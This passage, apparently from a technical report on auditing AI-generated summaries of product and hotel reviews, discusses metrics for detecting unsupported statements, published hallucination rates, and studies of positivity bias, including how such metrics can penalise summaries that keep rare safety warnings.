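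A stricter threshold is better for catching invented statements. Bhaskar and colleagues scored pairs of sentences from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (entailment), then rated how well 100 pairs with scores above 0.5 were supported. The average rating was 1.88 out of 2, so a high score was usually reliable. They did not rate pairs below 0.5, and a strict threshold probably rejects many statements that a reader would accept. An auditor can accept the statements that pass the strict check and have a person read the rest.

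Even a perfect NLI model would pass some false statements, because it doesn't check the reviews themselves. In one set of eight Amazon reviews for a heart-shaped pendant, a reviewer complains about ordering a purple phone case and receiving a black one. GPT-3.5's summary of the pendant mentions a "minor issue with wrong color sent". A review supports that statement, but the review is about a different product.

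### Opinion prevalence

Malon turned the counts into the opinion prevalence score. Let C(x, y) be 1 if the NLI model finds that text x implies text y, and 0 if not. For a product with m reviews x₁ to xₘ, the share of reviews that support a statement y is:

> (1/m) × Σᵢ C(xᵢ, y)

Averaging this over a summary's n statements gives the simple score from the earlier examples. Repeating the most popular opinion in different words would inflate that score, and so would stating something obvious, such as "It is a phone charger", which nearly every review implies. To prevent this, Malon multiplies each statement's count by two masks, factors that are either 0 or 1.

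The repetition mask, ρₖ, is 0 if any earlier statement in the summary implies statement k. The triviality mask, τₖ, is 0 if the statement follows from the mere fact of the purchase. To find out, the NLI model takes the sentence "I bought a phone charger" as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis. In symbols:

> ρₖ = (1 − C(y₁, yₖ)) × … × (1 − C(yₖ₋₁, yₖ))
>
> τₖ = 1 − C("I bought a phone charger", yₖ)
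>
> Opinion prevalence = (1/mn) × Σₖ τₖ ρₖ Σᵢ C(xᵢ, yₖ)

A masked statement adds nothing to the total but still counts toward n, so it lowers the average.

Take a second charger, also with eight reviews. Six reviewers say that it charges quickly, four that it is good value, and one that it caught fire. A summary with the first two opinions scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. Adding a third statement changes the score as follows:

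| Third statement | Reviews that support it | Score without masks | Score with masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| "It is a phone charger." | 8 | 0.750 | 0.417 |
| "It doesn't take long to charge a phone." | 6 | 0.667 | 0.417 |
| "It caught fire." | 1 | 0.458 | 0.458 |

The masks work as intended on the obvious statement and the repetition. But, as with the first charger, the fire warning also lowers the score, here from 0.625 to 0.458, so a company that used opinion prevalence alone to choose between drafts would pick the one without the warning. The warning lowers the score almost as much as a useless sentence does, and with one fire in a thousand reviews the two drops would be practically equal. Any new statement lowers the score if its support is below the summary's current average, so a warning about this charger would need support from at least five of the eight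 reviews to avoid lowering it.

Malon recommended combining the score with measures of other qualities, such as fluency and informativeness. His proposed search for hazards does not depend on the score.

### The greedy algorithm and what it exposes

To see how high the score could go, Malon wrote a program that builds a summary from the reviewers' own sentences. It is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it takes the best available option at each step and never reconsiders. The program:

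1. collects every sentence from every review and discards the trivial ones;
2. counts how many reviews support each remaining sentence;
3. sorts the sentences by that count;
4. goes down the list, adding each sentence unless one already in the summary implies it;
5. stops when the summary is about as long as one written by a person.

Malon compared the results with human summaries, sentences picked at random from the reviews, and four older summarization systems. Three of these systems, CopyCat, COOP and RecurSum, write new sentences from compressed versions of the reviews. The fourth, QT, copies sentences from groups of similar opinions.

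| Summaries of the 32 test products | Average opinion prevalence |
|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 0.474 |
| Written by people (three sets) | 0.218 to 0.238 |
| QT | 0.204 |
| COOP | 0.200 |
| Random sentences (three sets) | 0.179 to 0.193 |
| RecurSum | 0.175 |
| CopyCat | 0.175 |

People scored only slightly better than random selection. After masking, fewer than two reviews in eight supported the average statement in their summaries. Malon's explanation is that people can't easily remember, compare and count so many opinions. They may also have had other aims, such as including a useful detail that only one customer mentioned.

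Part of the greedy algorithm's lead may come from errors in the NLI model. The same model is used to choose the sentences and score the summary, so a sentence is more likely to be included if the model overestimates its support. The highest-scoring greedy summary, at 0.80, is for a camera handle. One of its five sentences is "I am going to use it with a camera with an active stabilizer", which is one customer's plan. For the summary to score 0.80, the model must have either counted all eight reviews as supporting each of the other four sentences or counted some reviews as supporting this plan.

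The greedy algorithm is also slow for popular products, because it compares every sentence with every review. Eight reviews of five sentences each need 320 comparisons, and a thousand such reviews need five million. Malon offered it to show that higher scores were possible, and he noticed that a few of its summaries contradicted themselves.

He had more practical success with a model that rewrote long review sentences as several short ones before summarization. This raised COOP's score from 0.200 to 0.237 and CopyCat's from 0.175 to 0.221, putting both in the human range. Random sentences scored lower after the same treatment.

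Hosking, Tang and Lapata (2024), in *Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization*, showed that a generic summary can score well despite Malon's masks. When they used "The rooms are clean and comfortable" as the summary of every hotel in a collection of Tripadvisor reviews, its opinion prevalence was 72%. The triviality mask doesn't exclude this sentence, because having booked a hotel doesn't imply that the rooms are clean, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between hotels. SummaC did worse as a measure of whole summaries, giving "The hotel was a building" a score of 99.9%.

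They address this by subtracting a penalty for statements that also fit other products. They define genericness as the average share of other products' summaries that support each statement, and the adjusted score is prevalence minus half the genericness. On the hotel reviews, CopyCat's summaries had a prevalence of 48.3%, higher than the 44.3% for summaries written by people. But CopyCat's genericness was 70.9%, so its adjusted score was only 12.9%, compared with 19.2% for the human-written summaries.

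The adjustment reduces the penalty for including a fire report, but a summary that omits the report can still score higher. Suppose that 60% of other chargers' summaries say the charger works quickly, 40% say it is good value and none mentions a fire. The two favorable statements then score 0.45 and 0.30, for an average of 0.375. The fire statement keeps its full 0.125, and adding it lowers the average to 0.292. This drop is half what it was before the adjustment.

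### FactSim

*FactSim* (Anghinoni and Sanchez, 2026) checks summaries of product reviews for the online marketplace MercadoLibre. GPT-4 reduces the reviews and the summary to pairs of words, one for a thing and one for its quality. For example, "The car is not fast at all" becomes (car, slow). Another model turns each pair into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists, from 0 to 1, indicates how close the pairs are in meaning.

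FactSim combines two averages. For coverage, the program takes each pair from the reviews, finds the most similar pair in the summary and averages those similarities. Common opinions count for more because they occur more often in the reviews. Consistency works in the other direction: each pair from the summary gets the similarity of its closest match in the reviews. An invented warranty should lower consistency, while an omission should lower coverage. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high:

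> FactSim = 2 × coverage × consistency / (coverage + consistency)

With this formula, adding an accurate statement, such as a true warning, never lowers a summary's FactSim score, however rare its subject, because one supporting review is enough for full consistency. Suppose the reviews of the second charger yield eleven pairs, six for fast charging, four for good value and one for the fire. To keep the arithmetic simple, let identical pairs have a similarity of 1 and all others 0. A summary that omits the fire has a coverage of 10/11 and a consistency of 1, so it scores 0.95. Adding the fire raises the score to 1. But the increase gets smaller as reviews accumulate. With one fire among a thousand pairs, omitting it lowers the score by only 0.0005.

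The weak point is the similarity measure, which can give opposite statements a high score. In the researchers' own test, "The car is quick" had a similarity of 0.84 to "The car is fast", and "The car is slow" had 0.76. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so models of this kind place them close together. A summary that called a dangerous charger safe might therefore score nearly as high as an accurate one. An NLI model can at least label the summary and the review as contradictory.

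Reducing each opinion to two words can also make a statement look invented when the reviews support it. For the heart-shaped pendant, Anghinoni and Sanchez list (pendant, recommended) as a fact that GPT-3.5 added without support from the reviews. But two of the eight reviewers did recommend it, one of them writing "Strongly recomend it!"

The researchers tested FactSim on summaries that 14 systems wrote for 100 sets of eight Yelp reviews. People had rated the summaries on four qualities. The researchers compared each metric's scores with these ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both put items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The table gives the results for whether a summary covers the main topics and whether its sentiment matches the reviews. BARTScore, a rival metric, estimates how probable the summary is as a continuation of the reviews.

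| Metric | Topics, ranking systems | Topics, ranking single summaries | Sentiment, ranking systems | Sentiment, ranking single summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactSim | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| BARTScore | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 as a judge | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| SummaC, whole reviews | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

FactSim was among the better metrics, though not the best. All the metrics were much better at ranking systems by average quality than at ranking different summaries of the same reviews. A company could use such a score to choose a summarizer, but it would be a poor basis for blocking an individual summary.

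The other two qualities were readability and whether the summary contradicted itself. Nobody had rated whether the reviews supported each statement, so the test doesn't show how well FactSim detects hallucinations. This may also explain why SummaC did poorly on this test after doing well on ReviewNLI, which tested only whether reviews supported a statement.

### Hotel highlights

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked annotators about unsupported statements in hotel highlights, which are short AI-written texts that advertise a hotel's attractions. The researchers worked with the travel site trivago, and the annotators compared each highlight with a description of the hotel.

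In one experiment, between 19 and 22 people judged each of 120 highlights. The researchers treated disagreement as information and used the share of people who saw a hallucination as the human score. They then measured how closely each automatic check followed that score, with 1 for a perfect match in ranking and 0 for none:

| Check | Correlation with human judgment |
|---|---|
| Newer NLI model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
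| Word overlap | 0.63 |
| BERTScore (similarity of words in context) | 0.57 |
| LaBSE (similarity of whole texts) | 0.12 |
| Older NLI model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

The two NLI models do the same job, but one was the best check in the study and the other was nearly useless. DeBERTa gave almost every highlight a probability close to 0 or 1. An auditor can't assume that an NLI model will work on reviews just because another one did.

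Counting shared words did almost as well as the best model, but it would probably do worse on summaries of reviews. A hotel description is short, so an invented detail tends to add a word the description doesn't contain. Two hundred reviews of a charger contain so many words that "year" and "warranty" may both appear even if no reviewer said the warranty lasts two years. Counting shared words also ignores negation, so it can't distinguish "caught fire" from "never caught fire".

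In a larger experiment, 124 crowdworkers checked 496 highlights for errors and found none in 58% of them. They marked information that was not in the description in 20% of all highlights, misleading information in 19% and plainly incorrect information in 7%. Some highlights had more than one type of error.

These rates are probably too high. Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, although the checks contained blatant errors, such as a promise of views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Experts reviewed a sample of 60 marked passages and found no error in 32. They expected 13 of the others to cause complaints and two to cause demands for compensation or serious damage to the company's reputation. The workers wrongly marked more passages when the description was long, perhaps because they gave up looking for the supporting text. Someone checking a summary against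 hundreds of reviews would face the same problem, with more text to search.

The correlations also fell sharply on this second set of judgments. The newer NLI model's correlation was only 0.22 for errors of any kind and 0.04 for incorrect statements. Because each highlight had two unreliable annotators, it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to the model.

### Language models as judges

An auditor can ask a large language model, instead of a small NLI model, whether a review supports a statement. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives a typical set of instructions. The model receives a source document and one sentence from its summary, and must answer 1 if the source directly supports every factual claim in the sentence and 0 otherwise. Paraphrases are acceptable, but "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful". For review summaries, the source would be a single review or a batch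 of them.

That instruction is stricter than the one Malon gave his crowdworkers, who accepted statements that a review mostly supported. It suits a search for hallucinations but would make common opinions look rarer than they are. An auditor can also require the judge to quote the supporting review, and ordinary software can then confirm that the quote appears in that review.

In the hotel study, Schmidtová and colleagues asked three language models to mark errors in the same highlights that the crowdworkers had annotated. The human annotators marked 320 errors in one set of annotations and 315 in the other. GPT-4o marked 556, often for nonsensical reasons, and Google's Gemma 3 marked 178. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but they were accurate. Asking the models to be more lenient made them report more errors. The researchers concluded that the models could not yet judge this task reliably,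 although Gemma 3 and o3-mini passed the attention check that most of the workers had failed.

A language model used as a judge can also give a different answer when it repeats the same check. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran language models three times on a standard collection of summaries with known errors. Llama 3.1 had an average balanced accuracy of 59.1% with a single run and 61.4% with the majority answer from three runs. Newer and larger models generally did better.

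An AI judge's test results depend heavily on which people supply the right answers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers. A model 64 times larger did not close the gap. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random, but the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the model's scores did. The two groups apparently had different ideas of a good summary. For a hallucination check, the labels should come from people who have read the reviews and applied a written definition of support.

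An LLM judge may also rank summaries sensibly while scoring them far too low. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found this in ratings of fluency. Experts gave most summaries full marks, and Gemma 3 matched their typical rating only 13% of the time, but its scores still correlated modestly with theirs. A company that blocks summaries below a fixed score needs to set that limit using its own labeled examples.

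*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared models' answers with people's on questions about summaries of public opinion, such as how well a summary represented someone's view. No correlation between the two sets of answers exceeded 0.4. How well a summary represents a view is a vaguer question than whether a review mentions a fire, and it may be harder for anyone to answer consistently.

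Newer models can do much better on narrow questions. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.7 judged whether shopping queries written by AI had added, dropped or changed anything in the shopper's original request. It agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 queries, catching 23 of the 25 hallucinations and raising seven false alarms. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.91, similar to that of Malon's crowdworkers. But the queries were short, and one person supplied all the reference labels, then corrected 11 of them after seeing where a committee of judges had unanimously disagreed with them. The result suggests that a current model could beat SummaC's 0.797 on reviews, but no one seems to have published a ReviewNLI score for such a model.

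Combining checks may help too. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) trained a model on human judgments to weight and combine several metrics, and the combined score matched people's ratings more closely than any single metric did. They worked with questions and dialogues, so a shop would need its own labeled reviews to train a similar model.

*Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules* (2025) shows why such labels are needed. It scored summaries of sports-shoe reviews with two automatic measures of support. G-Eval is a language model's rating, and AlignScore uses a model trained to compare texts. One system that summarized the reviews in portions scored 0.88 on G-Eval, the highest in the test, but only 0.54 on AlignScore. Another system scored 0.35 on G-Eval and 0.78 on AlignScore. A company could reach opposite conclusions about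 the two systems depending on which measure it chose.

### How often current models make unsupported statements

There appears to be no published hallucination rate for the leading models of late 2026 on customer reviews. The closest figure comes from Boytsov and colleagues' test of 341 Wayfair summaries. Apart from omissions, they found 21 summaries that misdescribed one or more aspects of the product and five that exaggerated or understated customers' overall opinion, about 8% in total. The figure is approximate because the categories don't separate invented claims from distorted ones and the published subtotals don't add up to 341. One person judged 90% of the products. Three people judged the other 10% and agreed 70% of the time, mostly disagreeing over whether an error was minor or major. The summaries came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old.

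Research on review summaries often doesn't measure whether the reviews support each statement. Marozzo and Iannicelli evaluated their 2026 method on how many topics it covered and how similar its summaries were to the full set of reviews. *OpinioRAG* (2025) compared hotel highlights with the review sentences they were based on, using software to extract the aspect, opinion and sentiment from each. The highlights matched the prevailing sentiment in those sentences about 88% of the time. But the researchers argued that their measures did not need testing against human judgment, so some of the mismatches could be errors by the extraction software.

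For other kinds of text there are more figures, and they vary widely:

| What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Older models summarizing several documents at once (2024) | Up to 75% of the content unsupported |
| Twelve models on the FaithJudge leaderboard (2025) | Hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B |
| Google's AI search summaries (2026) | About one claim in nine without support in the cited sources |

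The 75% figure comes from *From Single to Multi* (2024), which also asked models to summarize topics the documents did not cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary in 79% of cases. A review system that requests a paragraph on cleanliness for every hotel risks the same error when no guest has mentioned cleanliness.

The second row is from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). FaithJudge is itself a language-model judge, which is given examples of errors that people have marked. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the paper behind it, reports that trained detectors and language-model judges both still struggle to identify hallucinations. A related leaderboard from the software company Vectara tests models on summarizing articles, which seldom contradict themselves the way a set of reviews does. The search figure, from Petrova's (2026) *Over 10 percent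 of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries...*, is for answers drawn from web pages.

A company can measure its own rate of unsupported statements more directly by drawing 300 statements at random from its published summaries and having two people look for support in the reviews, with a third to settle disagreements. If they found 24 unsupported statements, the rate would be 8%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. If they found none, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%.

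## Keeping praise and complaints in proportion

After checking a summary's statements, an auditor compares how favorable the summary is with how favorable the reviews are. A simple method is to label every sentence in both as favorable (+1), unfavorable (−1) or neither (0), then subtract the reviews' average from the summary's. If the difference is zero, the summary is as favorable as the reviews.

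The result depends on how the auditor averages the reviews. Suppose three happy customers write one favorable sentence each and one unhappy customer writes five unfavorable ones. If favorable sentences score +1 and unfavorable ones score −1, the average of all eight sentences is −0.25. Averaging within each review first gives +0.5, because each customer then counts equally. The second method is better if the summary is meant to show buyers how many customers were satisfied.

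Anyone auditing many products also has to choose whether to count the direction of each gap when averaging. If one summary is 0.3 too favorable and another is 0.3 too unfavorable, the average gap is zero when direction counts, so there is no general tilt toward praise. But the average gap is 0.3 when direction is ignored, and both summaries mislead buyers.

### Tripadvisor's summaries of 905 hotels

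Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, found that Tripadvisor's AI summaries of hotels were more positive than the guest reviews. They compared the summaries for 905 hotels in 21 large US cities with 96,630 reviews posted between November 2024 and October 2025. They scored both with VADER, a program that uses a list of emotional words to rate text from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The summaries' scores also varied less than the reviews', so good and bad hotels looked more alike.

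The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings and for those with few reviews. It peaked at about 0.45 for hotels rated around 2.5 to 3 stars and fell toward zero for those with nearly perfect ratings. Quan and Shen suggest that training for helpfulness and safety makes models tend to write positively, and that models default to this tone when they have few reviews to summarize. Their study did not test these explanations. They also argue that such summaries could count as deceptive under US consumer law.

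They presented the results in March 2026 at a conference of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, the discussant, Holtz (2026), called the main result striking but asked whether it would hold with other measures of sentiment. He also thought one dataset and one summarizer were too little to support a general claim about AI, and suggested trying other models and instructions.

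### What the VADER formula does to the comparison

The question about measurement matters, because VADER's formula can create a gap even if a summary is perfectly proportionate. The program's code is public, in Hutto, Klein and colleagues, *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*. It looks up the value of each emotional word and adjusts it for the words nearby. For example, "not" multiplies the value by −0.74. If the text contains "but", the program halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. It then adds up all the values to get a total, S, and calculates:

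> score = S / √(S² + 15)

Because S is a total, not an average, the score quickly approaches 1 as favorable words add up. A total of 2 gives a score of 0.46, 6 gives 0.84 and 12 gives 0.95.

Suppose eight guests review a hotel, and each review contains eight emotional words worth two points apiece. Seven guests use only favorable words, so each of their reviews totals 16 and scores 0.97. The eighth uses only unfavorable words and scores −0.97. The average score is 0.73. A summary of the same length as a review, with seven favorable words and one unfavorable word, has exactly the right balance, but it totals 12 and scores 0.95. The gap is 0.22, almost the same as the 0.23 that Quan and Shen found.

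The same calculation for other mixtures of guests gives:

| Happy guests out of eight | Average review | Proportionate summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the study, the gap disappears when every guest is happy and grows, up to a point, as opinions become more mixed. An unhappy guest's review lowers the average a lot, but one unfavorable word hardly affects a summary full of favorable ones.

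This doesn't show that Tripadvisor's summaries are proportionate. The word values are invented, and real guests often mix praise and complaints in one review, which would shrink the artificial gap. The formula also doesn't explain why hotels with few reviews had larger gaps. But it could account for much of the measured difference, so the study is weaker evidence of bias than its large sample suggests. The Which? investigation is better evidence that some of Tripadvisor's summaries are too favorable, though it covered only a few hotels.

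Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the scores would avoid most of the problem. VADER's documentation, vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*, mentions a demonstration that splits longer texts into sentences. If each emotional word in the example had its own sentence, the reviews and the summary would both average 0.34. Quan and Shen don't specify in their slides which method they used, but they probably scored each summary as a whole, because a score of 0.94 requires a total of about 10.7, which few single sentences would reach. Repeating their analysis sentence by sentence would show how much of the gap remains.

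A study of the Chinese social network Weibo found a similar tilt without using VADER. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, examined AI summaries of the discussion under 2,421 trending hashtags. Weibo's system wrote each summary from about nine posts, although a hashtag had 266 on average. This allowed the researchers to separate the effect of choosing posts from the effect of writing the summary. They used a neural network that scores sentiment on a scale running roughly from −2 to 2:

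| Text | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 |
| Posts chosen for the summary | 0.45 |
| Summary | 1.04 |

Choosing the posts added only 0.06, while writing the summary added 0.59. If the same is true of review summaries, a carefully balanced sample of reviews would remove only a small part of the tilt. But discussions of trending news differ from hotel reviews. This study also compared the score of one whole summary with an average over many separate posts, so some of the difference could again come from the measurement.

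### Shifts in both directions

Other evidence suggests that AI can tone down praise too. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Each summary covered a single review, so the models did not have to weigh one customer's opinion against another's. GPT-4o-mini then classified every review and summary as positive, neutral or negative.

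The most common change was from positive to neutral. Adding up the changes in each direction gives a more even picture:

| Model | Positive to neutral | All shifts toward negative | All shifts toward positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.2% | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 21.2% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

For three of the four models, shifts that make reviews sound better and shifts that make them sound worse nearly cancel out. Only Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, strongly tended to make reviews sound worse.

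These are percentages of all the reviews, and Amazon reviews are mostly positive, so there was more praise to tone down than criticism. If, hypothetically, 750 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 150 negative, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have made about 10% of the positive reviews sound less positive and 35% of the negative ones sound less negative. Those results would match Quan and Shen's conclusion that AI softens unhappy customers' views most.

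Some of the changes may be errors by the classifier, GPT-4o-mini. In a test on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and its summary were independent, they alone could produce an apparent change in around 15% of cases, about the rate measured for three of the models. The errors probably aren't independent, because the two texts are so similar, but the true rates could still be well below the measured ones.

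A summary can be fair even if its sentiment label differs from the review's. In one example, a customer calls a tablet fun and useful, complains about its storage and connection, and finally says they are returning it. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary mentions the customization options and the apps, then the problems and the return, which gives a prospective buyer a fair account of what the customer concluded.

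Alessa and colleagues also checked whether the models favored the beginning of a review by dividing each review into thirds and measuring how similar the summary was to each part. In 5.4% to 7.6% of cases, the similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the beginning than for the middle. This could matter for a review that begins "Charges quickly and looks great" and mentions a fire several sentences later. But many reviewers put their main point first, so a summary that resembles the opening isn't necessarily unbalanced.

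The published version, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, covers more models and adds an experiment in which people were more willing to buy after reading a summary than after reading the original review. Its average rates are 26.42% for changes of sentiment and 10.12% for favoring earlier text, up from 21.86% and 5.94% in the first version. The first version's averages include news interviews, where the models changed the sentiment more often than in most reviews.

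### Rare complaints presented as common

Some of Amazon's sellers had the opposite worry from Quan and Shen. In late 2023, they told Bloomberg that the new summaries exaggerated criticism just before the holiday shopping season. The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* reprints the report, for which Bloomberg looked at dozens of summaries:

| Product | Complaint | Customers who complained | Total ratings | In the summary? |
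|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | Hard to use | 4 | Over 500 | Yes |
| Tennis balls | Smell | 7 | Over 4,300 | Yes |
| Mason jars | Rusting lids | 16 | Over 3,000 | Yes |
| Backpack | Cheap straps | Over 900 | 21,315 | No |

One of the three sentences in the board game's summary was about "mixed opinions on ease of use", which came from fewer than 1% of customers. Yet the backpack's summary left out a complaint made by about 4% of customers, roughly 25 times the share who disliked the smell of the tennis balls. The summaries did not consistently favor praise or criticism, and the number of customers who made a complaint did not determine whether it appeared.

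The percentages understate the complaints somewhat, because many customers leave a star rating without writing anything. Bloomberg doesn't explain how it chose its examples, so we can't tell from them how often Amazon's summaries exaggerated. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had heard very few concerns, that the summaries were increasing sellers' sales and that it would keep improving them.

Complaints are hard to keep in proportion partly because a short summary has so few sentences. A three-sentence summary can be entirely favorable or one-third unfavorable, but not 1% unfavorable. A summary that gave complaints only their exact share of space would never mention a complaint from one customer in a hundred. Stating the number solves this, because "Four of more than 500 customers found the game hard to use" takes up as much space as a vaguer sentence but doesn't mislead buyers about how common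 the problem is.

Sellers have good reason to object when a summary says "some customers" complained about the smell of tennis balls and only seven out of 4,300 did. But if those seven had reported burns, buyers would want to know. A rule that removes every complaint made by fewer than 1% of customers would fix the tennis ball summary, but it would also hide rare reports of burns.

### How minority opinions fare

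*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gives some idea of how much summaries underrepresent rare opinions. The researchers asked people whether their views were unusual, and also used software to find opinions with unusual content. The software converted each opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped the opinions by stance or topic, and picked out those least like their neighbors. Opinions found this way are more like a review that reports a fire among hundreds about charging speed than opinions that people called unusual themselves.

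A trained model then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. The researchers tested 18 language models on two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI had changed people's lives:

| Group of opinions | Shortfall on tariffs | Shortfall on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their view was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions with unusual content | 0.03 | 0.04 |

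The second row gives averages across the models. Groups picked at random differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority groups' smaller size did not cause the shortfalls.

The differences are consistent but small, and the scoring model's results correlated only moderately with people's judgments (about 0.48). An average can also hide whether a summary covers a particular opinion well or leaves it out.

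Unusual opinions can be unimportant. One opinion the software picked out came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. The same method applied to reviews might find a report of a fire, but it would also find harmless but odd uses of a product. Neither definition of a minority takes account of danger. The two definitions also picked out groups of people that overlapped by less than 10%, so a company that promises to protect minority opinions has to say which ones it means.

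The summaries' average scores improved as the number of opinions given to the models rose from 10 to about 100, then leveled off. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference, so the preference for earlier text that Alessa and colleagues found within single reviews may not carry over to sets of reviews.

### Attempts to correct the balance

Telling a model to be fair has had mixed results. Alessa and colleagues instructed models to summarize without bias and preserve the original sentiment. On Amazon reviews, this reduced Phi-3 Mini's rate of sentiment changes from 34.5% to 25.5% but increased Llama 3.2 3B's from 14.9% to 24.0% and Llama 3 8B's slightly, from 14.5% to 15.2%.

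They tested 15 methods, including this one, on the reviews. All 15 helped Phi-3 Mini and made Llama 3.2 3B worse, while three helped Llama 3 8B. A correction that worked on one model may not work on another, so a company should repeat the test whenever it changes models.

The best method for Llama 3 8B made the model less likely to use negative words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the researchers multiplied the weight of negative words by 0.3. This reduced the rate of sentiment changes from 14.5% to 13.6%, but it raised the share of summaries that favored the beginning of the review from 7.0% to 18.4%.

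This method could weaken safety warnings. Suppose a model is summarizing reviews of an overheating charger and gives "dangerous" a 50% chance of being the next word and "warm" a 20% chance. If "dangerous" is on the list of negative words, its weight falls from 50 to 15, and "warm" becomes more likely. The measured rate of sentiment changes might still improve, because the most common fault was making positive reviews sound less positive, but a buyer might not learn that the charger is dangerous. Alessa and colleagues did not check how the method affected reports of hazards.

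Another approach is to control which reviews the model reads. *Balanced and Token-Efficient Summarization of User Reviews via Stratified Sampling* sorts reviews by sentiment, topic and emotion, samples each group, and instructs the model to cover both strengths and weaknesses. Sorting by emotion might help keep a frightened customer's review in the sample. However, a summary that must always include a weakness could exaggerate the complaints about a product that almost everyone likes, giving a handful of them a third of the space, as Amazon's summary of the board game did.

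### Polarity calibration

A model can also learn to match the balance of the reviews. Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, observed that older systems exaggerated the majority view, usually by making a well-liked product sound even better. They used a classifier to estimate the probability that each sentence was positive, then averaged these probabilities to get the text's polarity, from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). Averaging the sentences avoids the problem with VADER's totals.

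The researchers first trained a model, Flan-T5, to imitate summaries written by people. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a summary, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn higher rewards. The reward has three parts:

> reward = α × polarity + β × content + γ × language

The polarity part is the negative of the distance between the summary's polarity and the reviews', so it is highest when the two match. The content part measures how similar the summary's meaning is to the reviews', and the language part estimates whether the summary is grammatical. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts.

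They tested the result on 200 Amazon products with up to 100 reviews each. The table shows the average gap in polarity between the summaries and the reviews. It also shows the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mismatches, and the word overlap with human summaries (ROUGE-1).

| Summaries | Average distance | Root mean squared error | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.141 | 0.179 | – |
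| GPT-4 | 0.175 | 0.201 | 23.1 |
| Flan-T5 before calibration | 0.178 | 0.215 | 29.2 |
| Flan-T5 with all three rewards | 0.153 | 0.182 | 28.4 |
| Flan-T5 with the polarity reward only | 0.125 | 0.155 | 25.2 |

Calibration reduced the average distance by 14%, which put the small model ahead of GPT-4 and close to the human summaries. With the polarity reward alone, the model matched the reviews' balance better than people did, but the content of its summaries got worse. A company that judged its summaries only by polarity could miss the same problem.

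The human figure doesn't show how closely people could match Amazon customers' balance if they tried. Those summaries came from professional review websites, whose writers may have judged the products for themselves and had no reason to match it. Hercules, a system that copied sentences from reviews, got a close match without calibration, with an average distance of 0.156. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the comparison doesn't show whether current models still need this kind of training.

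### Why a balanced summary can still hide a danger

In one of Lei and colleagues' examples, the uncalibrated model wrote only praise for a hiking boot. After calibration, the summary ended with "Some reports of blisters after a few months of use." That complaint is useful to a buyer, but the polarity reward doesn't depend on what a complaint is about, so one about the color of the laces could have received the same reward.

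Take a hotel whose reviews have a polarity of 0.75, and count each sentence of its summary as either 1 or 0. The summary has three favorable sentences, and the rest vary:

| Unfavorable sentences | Polarity of the summary | Distance from the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| "The decor is dated." | 0.75 | 0 |
| "Several guests got food poisoning." | 0.75 | 0 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.15 |

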